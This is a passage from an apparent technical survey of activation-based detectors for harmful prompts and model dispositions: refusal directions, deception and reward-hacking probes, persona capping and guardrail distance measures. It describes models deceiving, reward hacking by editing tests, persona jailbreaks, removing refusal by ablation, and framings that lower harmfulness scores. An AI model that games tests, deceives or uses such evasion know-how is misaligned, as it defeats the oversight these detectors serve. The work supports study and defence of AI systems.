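Llorente-Saguer tested models from four families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3). Each family supplied a base model without instruction training, an instruction-tuned model, and an "abliterated" version with the refusal mechanism removed. The 12 models have between 0.5 and 1.3 billion parameters. The 0.982 is the average across all of them, and individual scores ranged from 0.970 to 0.991. Random directions scored between 0.54 and 0.74 with the sign flipped wherever that raised the score, so those figures are a baseline for the result as well as 0.5.

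The test set included two collections of harmful prompts not used in the fitting, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. The average AUROC for separating harmful prompts from ordinary Alpaca instructions was 0.961 for HarmBench and 0.962 for JailbreakBench, compared with 0.992 for unseen AdvBench prompts. The lowest figure for any one model was 0.941.

A direction can be fitted from few examples. The plain difference of means stopped improving at about 50 examples per class, although Soft-AUC was still improving at 100. Most layers worked in three of the families, but in Qwen2.5 the AUROC fell below 0.80 across layers 2 to 20, so an operator who picked a middle layer by habit would have got a much worse detector from the same prompts.

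Larger versions of Qwen3.5, with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters, gave AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99. This suggests that the method holds up with scale within one model family, but 9 billion parameters is still small for a deployed model. All the prompts were single English requests without deliberate disguise. Two dedicated classifiers did better on the same test set, with AUROCs of 0.994 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.998 for WildGuard, so the reason to use the direction is that it takes little compute.

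### Two directions from one layer

The recipe leaves the choice of pooling to whoever builds the detector, and different choices produced the two directions 73° apart. Llorente-Saguer compared them on the four instruction-tuned models, using the same prompts, chat template and layer for both. A random direction lay about 88° from the difference of means, so the two directions overlap only slightly more than chance would predict.

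Each had an average AUROC of 0.99 on activations pooled in its own way and still reached between 0.91 and 0.99 on activations pooled the other way. Two very different directions can both separate the same classes perfectly, as an example with two numbers per vector shows. Suppose all the benign vectors lie within 1 of (0, 0) and all the harmful ones within 1 of (5, 5). Along the direction (1, 0), benign prompts score between −1 and 1 and harmful ones between 4 and 6. Along (0.29, 0.96), which is 73° away, benign prompts score between about −1 and 1 and harmful ones between about 5.2 and 7.3.

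Suppose a new kind of prompt is at (5, 0). It scores 5 along the first direction, in the middle of the harmful range, and about 1.5 along the second, just outside the benign range. Two directions with the same AUROC can therefore give conflicting scores for any prompt that is unlike the test data. In the experiment, the two kinds of pooling also gave different vectors for the same prompt, which could cause further conflicts.

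To test whether the two directions carried the same signal, Llorente-Saguer removed the last-token direction from all the activations, so that every prompt scored zero along it, and then fitted a new direction to what remained. AUROC fell by 0.19 to 0.40 with last-token pooling but changed by at most 0.02 with max-pooling.

A fitted direction therefore separates particular prompts under a particular layer, template and pooling method, and calling it "the" intent vector is an overstatement. Llorente-Saguer acknowledges that it is still unknown whether the two directions reflect one underlying feature or separate features. An operator should store all of those settings with the vector, and refit and retest it whenever any of them changes.

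Further training can also change the direction. In three of the families, the directions for the base and instruction-tuned models were between 17° and 39° apart, and the base model's direction worked nearly as well on the tuned model as the tuned model's own. In Gemma-3, the angle was 73°, and AUROC dropped from 0.979 to 0.922. A direction fitted to the tuned Gemma model worked well, so the model still encoded the information, but the base model's direction captured it less well.

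### Harmfulness and refusal

A high AUROC is evidence that a direction separates two sets of prompts, but the model may not use that direction. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations along the direction and see whether the model behaves differently. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did this with 13 chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. They took the difference between the mean activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, measured at the tokens that a chat template inserts after the user's text. In each model they found one direction that controlled refusal. Removing it largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

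In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that the direction mainly represents refusal. Later researchers had often taken it to represent harmfulness, because it came from comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. The paper studies three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and compares the last token position in the user's text with the last token position in the template that follows it.

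The useful cases were harmful prompts that a model accepted and harmless prompts that it refused. Llama-3, for instance, refused a question about how to "strangle options", a trading strategy. At the end of the user's text, activations grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful prompt that the model later accepted was closer to the other harmful prompts than to the harmless ones. At the end of the template that follows the user's text, activations grouped by refusal, and the same prompt was closer to the harmless prompts that the model accepted. When Zhao and colleagues left out these template tokens, Llama-3's refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 96 to 59 per cent, and the other two models also refused less often.

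They then tested the two directions by asking the model, after each prompt, whether the prompt could cause harm, and telling it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless prompt the right answer is "No", which is also a way of refusing. Adding the harmfulness direction pushed the answer towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". If the two directions carried the same signal, they should have pushed the answer the same way. The cosine between them was also low, about 0.1 on Llama-2.

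Results from the abliterated models agree with this. In Llorente-Saguer's model-by-model figures, AUROC with Soft-AUC differed by at most 0.007 between an abliterated model and the instruction-tuned original. Removing a model's ability to refuse evidently leaves most of the harmfulness signal in place.

Ordinary test sets can hide the difference between the harmfulness and refusal signals. The three models that Zhao and colleagues studied refused 96 to 100 per cent of AdvBench prompts, so on those prompts a refusal detector would look like an excellent harmfulness detector. Llorente-Saguer got a higher AUROC at the end of the template (0.993), where the refusal signal is strongest, than with max-pooling. But an operator who chose that position for its AUROC might get a detector that repeats some of the model's own mistakes. The detector would tend to give high scores to harmless prompts that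 the model wrongly refuses and low scores to jailbreaks that suppress refusal.

Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard on the harmfulness signal instead. At each layer, it measures the cosine similarity between the prompt's activation and the average harmful activation, then subtracts the similarity to the average harmless one. It flags the prompt if the average difference across layers is positive. Of the persuasion prompts that got past Qwen2, it caught 75 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for Llama Guard 3. Of the jailbreak-template prompts that got past the same model, it caught 54 per cent, compared with 91 per cent for Llama Guard 3. When they retrained a model on up to 400 examples of accepting harmful requests, it refused much less often, but the harmfulness score barely changed. They describe their work as an existence proof and report that Latent Guard can fail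 on prompts unlike those used to build it.

Neither signal is likely to be a single direction. A follow-up, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026), finds a distinct direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Adding any of these directions has a similar effect, though, making the model refuse more often both when it should and when it shouldn't. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can control refusal.

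Zhao and colleagues fitted separate harmfulness and refusal directions for each category of harm in Qwen2, and found that the harmfulness directions varied more. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal direction. A harmfulness direction fitted to one kind of harm may therefore work less well on another, so an operator whose policy covers several kinds should check each one separately.

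### Purpose or content

Llorente-Saguer calls the quantity that the direction measures "harmful intent", but the labels contain no information about anyone's purpose. A prompt counted as harmful if it came from AdvBench, HarmBench or JailbreakBench, and as benign if it came from Alpaca or the safe part of XSTest. The two groups differ in whether the thing requested is harmful, so a direction can separate them without capturing why anyone asked for it.

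The other studies have similar gaps. Goel and colleagues also write about "harmful intent", but they train their probe to predict whether a prompt will lead to a harmful response, which depends on the model as well as the user. Zhao and colleagues ask their models whether a prompt could cause harm, which concerns the prompt's consequences rather than the user's purpose.

The safe XSTest prompts contain alarming words, so they partly check whether the score just counts such words. It probably doesn't, because Llorente-Saguer's directions separated these prompts from harmful ones with average AUROCs of 0.975 to 0.998. But the safe and harmful prompts also request different things, so the check still tests for differences in content. It also didn't use XSTest's matching unsafe prompts. The safe XSTest prompts were slightly easier to separate from harmful prompts than the Alpaca instructions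 were, which is surprising for a set designed to cause confusion. Differences in style between the collections may be part of the explanation.

The subtraction in the recipe shows why content and purpose are hard to tell apart. As a simplification, suppose that a prompt's vector is the sum of a content part c and a purpose part p. The difference of means is then

(c_H − c_B) + (p_H − p_B)

where each letter stands for the average over the harmful or benign prompts. AdvBench and Alpaca differ in content, so the first bracket is large, and nothing in the data reveals whether the second contributes anything. To isolate purpose, a researcher would need harmful and benign prompts that make the same requests and differ only in the reason. The content averages would then be equal and the first bracket would vanish.

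Stated reasons seem to affect these vectors, but not in a way that helps the defender. Ahmed and colleagues found that harmful requests inside a research or educational framing received an average harm probability of 0.05, compared with 0.79 for requests followed by adversarial noise. The framing may have lowered the score through the reason it gave, or by surrounding the harmful words with harmless ones, which dilutes an average over tokens. Zhao and colleagues found that persuasive rewording sometimes made the harmfulness score negative, as if the request were harmless. In both experiments the underlying request was still harmful, and anyone willing to lie about their reasons could use the wording that lowered its score.

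## Encoding what a model is disposed to do

People can label a user's intent by reading the prompt and guessing what the sender wants, though they often disagree. Nobody can label a model's disposition by reading its output in this way, because a false answer could be a lie, a mistake or a line in a story, and the transcript may look the same in each case. Researchers therefore make their own examples by instructing a model to behave badly, giving it a role in which it would, or training it to. They then label the model's activations according to the set-up they used. A probe fitted to these labels detects the set-up, and detects the disposition only to the extent that the two are correlated.

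### What the labels leave open

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. They argue that researchers lack the clear examples needed to test a detector for it.

Misleading behaviour can be a trained reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice misleads her, but it may not be aiming to make her believe anything. Smith and his co-authors compare it to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who has obviously stopped believing it, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. The equivalent test for a model is to change the evidence about what its audience believes and see whether its behaviour changes.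 This takes several related runs, so a single transcript isn't enough to establish that a model intends to mislead.

Role-play raises a different doubt, because an actor who speaks false lines isn't trying to fool the audience. One prompt in MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether some classified documents are safe after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, which the benchmark's rules count as dishonest. But the answer described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. When Smith and colleagues asked the same model who was most likely to have written prompts like this, it often named an AI safety researcher. If the model was playing a part, the activations behind its answer may contain no intent to deceive.

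A prompt can also change what the model treats as true. When Gemini was given a system prompt saying that it was Qwen, another company's model, it was very hard to persuade otherwise. Smith and colleagues conclude that the prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, "I am Qwen" is an honest answer that a careless researcher would label as a lie.

Labels are clearer when the model's written reasoning spells out a plan to deceive. But if every deceptive example in a test set contains such a plan, a detector can score well by recognising written plans, and the test won't show whether it can detect deception that the model doesn't write down.

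### Trait directions from opposite instructions

A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, such as malice or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The method comes from Chen and colleagues (2025), and *Persona Matters* (2026) applies it as follows:

1. Write five instructions that encourage the trait and five that encourage its opposite.
2. Choose 20 questions likely to bring the trait out, and generate answers to them under both kinds of instruction.
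3. Have another language model score each answer out of 100, and keep only answers that reach 50 both for showing the intended trait and for making sense.
4. Average the activations over the tokens of the answers, and subtract the average for the opposite trait from the average for the trait.
5. Use the result from a layer about halfway through the model.

The vector is a difference of means, calculated the same way as the direction for harmful prompts but from tokens the model wrote. This makes it better evidence about the model than an average over a user's words would be. The filter in the third step removes cases where the model ignored the instruction. It can't distinguish a model that is malicious because the prompt told it to be from one that would be malicious anyway, since the model produced every malicious example on request.

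The recipe needs little human labelling, so researchers can apply it to many traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses it for 53. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), which defines a persona as a behavioural disposition, applies it to models at successive stages of training. Researchers can extract a vector only once the model is fluent enough to write the contrasting answers, so a failure to find one early in training doesn't mean the disposition is absent.

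### Probes for deception

A deception probe uses the same kind of contrast, but between honest and deceptive instructions instead of opposite traits. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built probes this way that reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception they had not been trained on. According to Smith and colleagues, that research used a scenario in which the model plays Alpha, a trading bot that receives an illegal tip and later has to tell its boss whether it used inside information. The model might be deceiving the boss or writing Alpha's part for a user who knows the story is fictional.

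Some high probe scores have simpler explanations. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained on honest and false answers to 12 geography questions. It then separated lies from honest answers perfectly in science and history. The lies in all three subjects followed the same template, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template rather than a general representation of lying.

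*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) varied the style of the text rather than its subject. Probes with an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data performed far worse when the style changed. Adding varied styles to the training data raised the average back to between 0.979 and 0.983, even on styles absent from that data, so this weakness is fairly easy to fix. A single direction did much worse than a probe with several dimensions, reaching only 0.61 to 0.80. An operator who reduces deception to one signed distance may therefore lose much of the signal.

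More varied text doesn't help if the labels are ambiguous. Suppose the prompt prescribes the true answer in every training example, so that "Paris" is both the true capital of France and the answer the prompt calls for. Labeling the examples by truth then gives the same labels, and so the same probe, as labeling them by what the prompt prescribes. The two sets of labels differ only when a prompt prescribes a false answer, and then they are opposites. *The Truth Was Never Gone* points out that on those examples, the probe's AUROC for detecting the truth and its AUROC for detecting the prescribed answer must add up to one.

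In one comparison, two probes were both perfect on new examples in which truth and prescription agreed. On the same set of trials where truth and prescription disagreed, one probe scored 0.986 and the other 0.080. The second score is far below chance, so that probe still responded to something related to the truth, but it ranked the answers almost backwards. It would have scored 0.920 as a detector of the prescribed answer. Anyone training such a probe should include prompts that prescribe false answers, because testing only on prompts that prescribe true ones would not have revealed the difference.

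### Probes for reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a good score from an automated grader without doing the task, for example by deleting the test that a program fails. Reward hacking is easier to label than deception because it often leaves evidence in the files.

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions, then trained a classifier to tell the two copies' activations apart. They labeled the activations by which copy produced them, not by what the output contained. For each token, the classifier estimates the probability that the activations came from the reward-hacking copy. The monitor averages these probabilities over tokens and layers and raises an alarm when the average reaches 0.5. They repeated this with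 three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

With these labels, a harmless answer from the hacking copy counts as an example of hacking, so the classifier could succeed by recognising the fine-tuning rather than the hacking. To test this, Wilhelm and colleagues ran the monitor on further copies whose training data was between 5 and 90 per cent reward hacking, and compared its alarms with GPT-4o's judgement of each answer. The F1 score ranged from 0.76 to 0.95, so the monitor evidently detects something related to the behaviour, although GPT-4o's judgements are also imperfect.

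In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled behaviour directly. They collected 173,561 attempts by an 8-billion-parameter model at programming problems, with up to three rounds of writing and testing code. A language model judged whether the final files contained a shortcut, such as altered tests or hard-coded answers. A stricter label also required the shortcut to work, meaning that the code passed the visible tests but failed a hidden set.

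The choice between these labels mattered more than the choice of detector. Where the agent could edit the tests, detectors trained to flag all shortcuts found them with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.998. Detectors trained to flag only successful shortcuts scored between 0.13 and 0.65, and most ranked shortcuts below honest work. This is because only 294 of the 11,003 shortcuts in the training data for this setting met the stricter label, so the other 10,709 were labelled acceptable. An agent that tries to cheat and fails has shown much the same disposition as one that succeeds, but a label based on success puts them in opposite classes.

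Activations added less than one might expect. Jiang and colleagues calculated AUROC separately for each programming problem and averaged the results, so a detector could not raise its score by recognising which problems were easy to cheat on.

| Evidence | Editable tests | Read-only tests | All problems | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the final files | 0.991 | 0.973 | 0.985 | 1.2 ms |
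| Activations | 0.981 | 0.997 | 0.987 | 3.2 ms |
| Both | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 8.4 ms |

The judge based its labels on the files, so it's unsurprising that simple features of the files predict them. Activations have the advantage of being available before the files are finished. Three quarters of the way through the agent's final turn, the activation detector already had an AUROC of 0.949.

The prompt had invited most of these shortcuts. It told the agent to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", and the read-only version specifically mentioned recognising the example inputs and printing the expected outputs. An earlier prompt that didn't mention this produced no cheating in 160 attempts, and the rate was about 1 per cent in a larger collection. The combined detector caught 99 per cent of shortcuts and flagged 1 per cent of honest attempts. If those rates held for uninvited cheating,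 1,000 attempts would include about 10 shortcuts, and the detector would raise about 20 alarms, half of them false.

### The Assistant Axis

The probes described so far target a particular kind of bad behaviour. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) instead measures departures from a model's usual behaviour. Chat models normally act as a helpful AI assistant, but a prompt or a long conversation can move them into another character. The study covers three open models with 27, 32 and 70 billion parameters.

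The researchers listed 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. The model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A language model judged how fully each answer took on the role. The researchers averaged the activations over the answers that took on the role to get a vector for it. They also recorded the model answering these questions as itself.

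Principal component analysis gave the directions along which the role vectors varied most. In all three models, the strongest direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as evaluator and consultant. The model's default state lay 3 per cent of the range from the consultant end. On the next nine directions, it lay somewhere in the middle. As far as the activations show, these characters differ mainly in how much they resemble the Assistant.

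The Assistant Axis makes this direct:

v = m_A − m_R

where m_A is the average activation in the default state and m_R is the average of the vectors for roles that the model fully played. The dot product of an activation with v, scaled to length one, gives the model's position. A high value means that the model is close to its usual persona.

A low value of m_R doesn't show which character the model has taken on, because m_R averages over every character other than the Assistant. Lu and colleagues had models play a role in one turn and asked them a harmful question in the next. The farther the first answer was from the Assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, but the correlation was only moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the Assistant end, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. Distance alone doesn't distinguish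 innocent departures from dangerous ones, as with the recipe request to a payroll agent.

In conversations with simulated users, the models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with code or writing. They moved away from it, even without an attack, when a user described emotional distress or pressed them about their own consciousness.

### Limiting activations to a normal range

Lu and colleagues turned the axis into a boundary with a method they call activation capping. At each chosen layer, a program compares the position of every activation h with a minimum τ and corrects it if it is too low:

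h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The angle brackets denote the dot product, and v has length one. Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 5. An activation at (4, 5) has a position of 6.4, so the minimum in the formula is 0 and nothing changes. An activation at (1, 2) has a position of 2.2, which is 2.8 below τ. The program adds 2.8 times v, which moves the activation to (2.68, 4.24) and raises its position to 5. The component of the activation perpendicular to the axis doesn't change.

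Capping sets a permitted region for the model itself. Everything on one side of a flat boundary is allowed, and the program moves anything on the other side to the nearest permitted point. The model keeps running but answers differently, whereas a request filter can only block or allow a request.

To set τ, the researchers took the positions of 912,000 answers, given in the default persona and in other roles, and compared several percentiles as limits. The 25th percentile gave the best trade-off between safety and ability. It is also roughly the average position of the default answers, which is surprisingly low given that the default persona lies at the far end of the range of roles. If the limit is at that average, many ordinary activations must fall below it, so the cap probably alters a good deal of normal behaviour as well as abnormal behaviour. Capping a single layer had little useful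 effect. The best settings covered 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

The test for harm used 1,100 jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful character. Without capping, the three models gave harmful answers to these prompts 65 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent when asked the same questions without the character. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent. Scores on four benchmarks, covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, did not fall overall, and a few rose slightly.

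A cut of that size from those starting rates would still leave roughly 26 to 35 per cent of the jailbreaks working. The figure may also be slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the layers and the limit based on results on these same measures. They also replayed a few conversations with the cap in place. In one, a simulated user had told Llama that they wanted to leave the world behind, and the original reply endorsed the idea. With the cap, its reply treated the messages as signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. The benchmarks did not cover writing and role-play that users legitimately want, although a limit on leaving the Assistant persona seems most likely to damage these abilities.

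The boundary also depends on language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis for Qwen in 31 languages. The cosine between the English axis and the others ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Two separate English extractions had a cosine of 0.969 with each other, and two Swahili ones had 0.886, so noise accounts for only part of the gap.

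They then compared the model's default state in each language with the limit calibrated in English. The default state lay inside the permitted region only in English. In the other 30 languages, the cap would treat normal behaviour as a departure, and push hardest in those with the least text on the web. The comparison covers only the positions of these states, so it doesn't show whether the cap would make answers better or worse. But an operator who copied the English limit into a multilingual service would be intervening in almost every non-English conversation.

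### The intention quotient

A definition in *Towards Responsible AI* does without activations. It compares an agent's conduct with what other agents could have done in the same place. The method needs a complete model of the environment, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each and the probability of every result. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. For a chosen outcome, a program calculates the probability of reaching it under the policy most likely to do so (P_max), under the policy least likely to (P_min), and under the agent's own policy (P_ag). Then

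agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P_ag − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Suppose the outcome is a leaked credential. The most leak-prone policy leaks it with probability 0.9, the most careful with probability 0.1, and the agent with probability 0.7. Agency is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the agent's choices matter a great deal, and the quotient is (0.7 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.75. Over a sequence of states, the program averages the quotients, giving more weight to states where agency was high.

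Under the definition, a quotient of 0.75 or more counts as evidence that the agent intended the outcome, and 0.25 or less as evidence that it didn't. The result is inconclusive if the quotient falls in between or if average agency is below 0.5. The thesis describes these thresholds as "reasonable arbitrary choices" and recommends adjusting them to the standard of proof that a case requires.

Its example is a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a wet road, with a parked truck blocking the view. The quotient was 0.73, but agency was only 0.18 because no driver could have changed the outcome much on that road. The program therefore generated variations of the accident, some with a drier road or no truck. Across 21 versions, the quotient rose to 0.84 and agency to 0.50, which was enough for a verdict of intent. The verdict was correct, since the car was programmed to hit the pedestrian if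 it got the chance. A cautious car scored 0.14. A reckless car that ignored pedestrians scored 0.53 and still had no verdict after 100 versions, which seems fair because recklessness is neither intent nor its absence.

A high quotient can still reflect a side effect rather than an aim. Bob, who burned down his garage for the insurance money, also made it nearly certain that Alice's car would burn. His quotient for destroying the car is close to 1 when the comparison includes everything he could have done, although Ward and colleagues' definition counts the loss as a side effect. The thesis allows the analyst to avoid this result by restricting which policies are compared, but the analyst must already know about the money. If the comparison includes only policies that get Bob the money, and all of them involve the fire, his agency over the car drops to zero.

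False beliefs cause a similar problem. A car that misreads a 30 km/h sign as 80 will appear to speed on purpose, which is why the thesis claims only to find evidence of intentional behaviour. For language models, modelling the environment is a greater obstacle. The simulated street alone had about 120,000 states, and nobody can list every message that an agent with an email account might send. An operator could estimate P_ag by running the agent many times in a test environment, but finding the most and least leak-prone policies for comparison would be much harder.

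### From an active direction to an intention

A high score from a probe for leaking secrets means that an agent's activations resemble those in the examples labelled as leaks. Concluding that the agent intends to leak a secret requires further evidence.

Steering experiments show that the axis affects behaviour and isn't just correlated with it. Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations, as Arditi and colleagues did with refusal. When Lu and colleagues steered Qwen away from the Assistant end, a model told to be an economist stopped describing itself as an AI and claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Yoo and colleagues used a jailbreak that assigns the model an immoral character, in nine languages. Without steering, the model clearly helped with harmful requests 51 per cent of the time. This fell to 23 per cent with a strong push towards the Assistant end and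 rose to 58 per cent with a weaker push away from it.

Even if steering along a direction changes a model's behavior, that doesn't establish what a high score means without steering. Strong steering can produce states that the model would never reach on its own. Two of the three models in Lu and colleagues' study began to write mystical prose when steered far enough, but an ordinary low score doesn't indicate that kind of writing. A direction that can change an answer may also contribute little to most answers.

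A direction can also be active because the model is representing someone else's intent. A model has to represent the fraud to summarise a fraudster's email, the villain's plans to help a novelist, and the author's aims to correctly reject a malicious web page. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) tries to separate the model's own traits from those it represents in a user by extracting two vectors for each trait. One comes from instructions that give the model the trait, and the other from cases in which the model responds to a user who has it. Both use activations from the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Comparing a new activation with both vectors would at least indicate which explanation fits better, although one prompt can involve both.

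The test data needs to include agents that read a planted instruction and ignore it. If every agent in the test either reads a clean page and moves the credential safely or reads a page with a planted instruction and leaks it, a probe that merely detects planted instructions would get a perfect AUROC. In about three quarters of the attacks that Copty and colleagues simulated, the agent did not carry out the attacker's whole objective. A probe that responded to the attacker's intent would have flagged those runs too.

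## Computing the distance

After an encoder produces a vector, the system computes how far that vector lies from the permitted region. The distance formula depends on the region's shape, and two reasonable shapes can give opposite rankings of the same two requests.

Suppose an operator has four benign examples, at (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). Their average, the benign centre, is (0, 0). Their standard deviation is 2 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Two new requests arrive, encoded as A = (4, 0) and B = (0, 3).

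| Measure | A | B | Farther out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance from the centre | 4 | 3 | A |
| Mahalanobis distance from the centre | 2 | 3 | B |
| Deviation from the usual angle | 1.4 | 0 | A |
| Distance to the nearest benign example | 2.24 | 2.83 | B |
| Half-space, signed distance | 0.4 | 0.4 | Tie |
| Polytope, signed distance | 1 | −0.5 | A |
| Cone, signed distance | −0.16 | 0.08 | B |

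The first four measures have no boundary until the operator picks a cut-off. For the last three, a negative number means the request is inside the permitted region.

### A flat boundary

A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The boundary consists of the points where w · x + b = 0, for some weights w and constant b, and the signed distance is

d(x) = (w · x + b) / ‖w‖

With w = (3, 4) and b = −10, the raw score is 3×4 + 4×0 − 10 = 2 for A and 3×0 + 4×3 − 10 = 2 for B. Each unit of movement straight towards the boundary lowers the raw score by ‖w‖, which is 5 here, so both points are 2/5 = 0.4 units outside the permitted region. Doubling w and b doubles the raw score but does not change the boundary or the distance.

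A half-space suits an operator who has labelled examples of both classes that differ mainly along one direction. The operator can get one from logistic regression, or from the difference of means and a chosen threshold. Its weakness is that it is unbounded, so it includes points that look nothing like the benign examples. For instance, the point (−100, −100) is 142 units inside this region.

### Distance from a benign centre

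An operator with only benign examples can measure a request's distance from the average of those examples. With Euclidean distance, the permitted region is a ball. A ball of radius 3.5 around (0, 0) excludes A and admits B. This is a poor result because benign requests often vary by 2 along the first axis but seldom by 3 along the second.

Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

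Here μ is the benign centre and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each entry varies and how each pair of entries varies together. In the example the two entries vary independently, so the formula is equivalent to dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation and then measuring length as usual. A is at distance 4/2 = 2 and B is at distance 3/1 = 3. The permitted region is now an ellipse (an ellipsoid in more dimensions), and setting its boundary at distance 2.5 includes A and excludes B. If two entries normally rise together, the formula also gives a large distance to a request in which one rises and the other falls, even when neither value is unusual alone.

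Estimating the covariance matrix takes a lot of data. For activations with 4,096 entries, the matrix has about 8.4 million separate values to estimate. If the operator has fewer examples than entries, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so the operator can't use the formula as it stands. With only a few hundred benign prompts, the operator has to simplify, for example by keeping only the variance of each entry or by reducing the number of entries first.

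*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses Mahalanobis distance to detect new kinds of jailbreak. Its guardrail is GPT-2, a small and old language model, fine-tuned to label prompts safe or unsafe. For each prompt, the system averages the token vectors in the second-to-last layer and measures the distance from this average to the centre of known safe prompts and to the centre of known unsafe ones, using the same covariance matrix for both. If the smaller distance exceeds a cut-off, the system treats the prompt as a new kind of attack and uses it to update the guardrail.

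The smaller distance measures how familiar a prompt is, not whether it is permitted. Suppose the known unsafe prompts are centred at (6, 0), with the same spread as the benign ones. A is 2 from the safe centre and 1 from the unsafe one, so its score is 1. B is 3 from the safe centre and about 4.2 from the unsafe one, so its score is 3. A scores lower because it resembles known unsafe prompts, and only the separate safe-or-unsafe classifier can block it.

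The test used 1,050 jailbreaks made by ten methods as unfamiliar inputs and 954 plainly worded prompts, 640 of them unsafe, as familiar ones. Mahalanobis distance reached an F1 of 96.1 per cent and beat three other ways of detecting the unfamiliar inputs. Of the prompts it flagged, 96.8 per cent were jailbreaks, so it wrongly flagged about 33 of the 954 familiar prompts.

The task was easier than it sounds. Training had already used 17,176 jailbreaks from another collection as examples of unfamiliar text. The prompts that defined the two centres were all under 100 characters, so length alone may have made the longer jailbreak templates look unusual. Every unfamiliar prompt in the test was also an attack, so the test did not measure how often harmless unfamiliar prompts are flagged. For example, one of the ten attack methods is translation into Zulu. The work grew out of a customer assistant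 for a toll-road company, and a customer who asked that assistant about an invoice in Zulu might well be flagged too. The update could then teach the classifier to block such questions.

### Angle from a reference direction

The angle between two vectors does not depend on their lengths. This can be useful inside a language model, where each layer adds its output to a running total and activations tend to grow longer with depth. Both this growth and changes in direction affect Euclidean distance.

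Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, builds a detector from angles and 200 benign prompts. It takes the last token's activation for each prompt and finds the direction c, of length one, along which the benign activations vary most. The angle for a new activation h is

θ = arccos(h · c / ‖h‖)

The detector fits a bell curve to the benign angles and scores a new prompt by how many standard deviations its angle lies above or below their average. The reference for these angles is a direction of variation, though the paper also tests the benign average as the reference for comparison.

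Counting deviations in both directions mattered. In the chat version of Qwen3.5-0.8B, benign prompts averaged 67° and harmful ones 103°. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, benign prompts averaged 101° and harmful ones 75°. A rule that treated larger angles as more harmful would have worked on the first model but failed badly on the second.

The detector reached AUROCs of 0.937 to 0.964 on six small models, using harmful prompts only to choose the layer. In a follow-up a month later, Llorente-Saguer measured the angle from the benign average in 12 models and got AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.77. At a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of benign prompts, this method caught at most 1.2 per cent of harmful ones.

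The change of reference direction can't explain most of the drop, because the angle from the benign average also fell, from AUROCs of about 0.91–0.95 in the first study to 0.60–0.77 in the second, on the same two model families. The most likely explanation is the final punctuation, which only the follow-up removed. All the harmful prompts in the first study came from AdvBench, so a detector that reads only the last token could succeed by detecting a full stop. That would also explain why the harmful angles were tightly bunched, with a standard deviation of 2 or 3 degrees, against 10 to 16 for benign prompts. The follow-up also changed the pooling and added harmful prompts from other collections, so punctuation may not account for the whole drop.

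The problem seems to come from choosing the reference direction without harmful examples. When Llorente-Saguer used 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts to choose it, the angle reached a mean AUROC of 0.962. Its AUROC also stayed above 0.95 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5, where the dot product with a fitted direction did badly.

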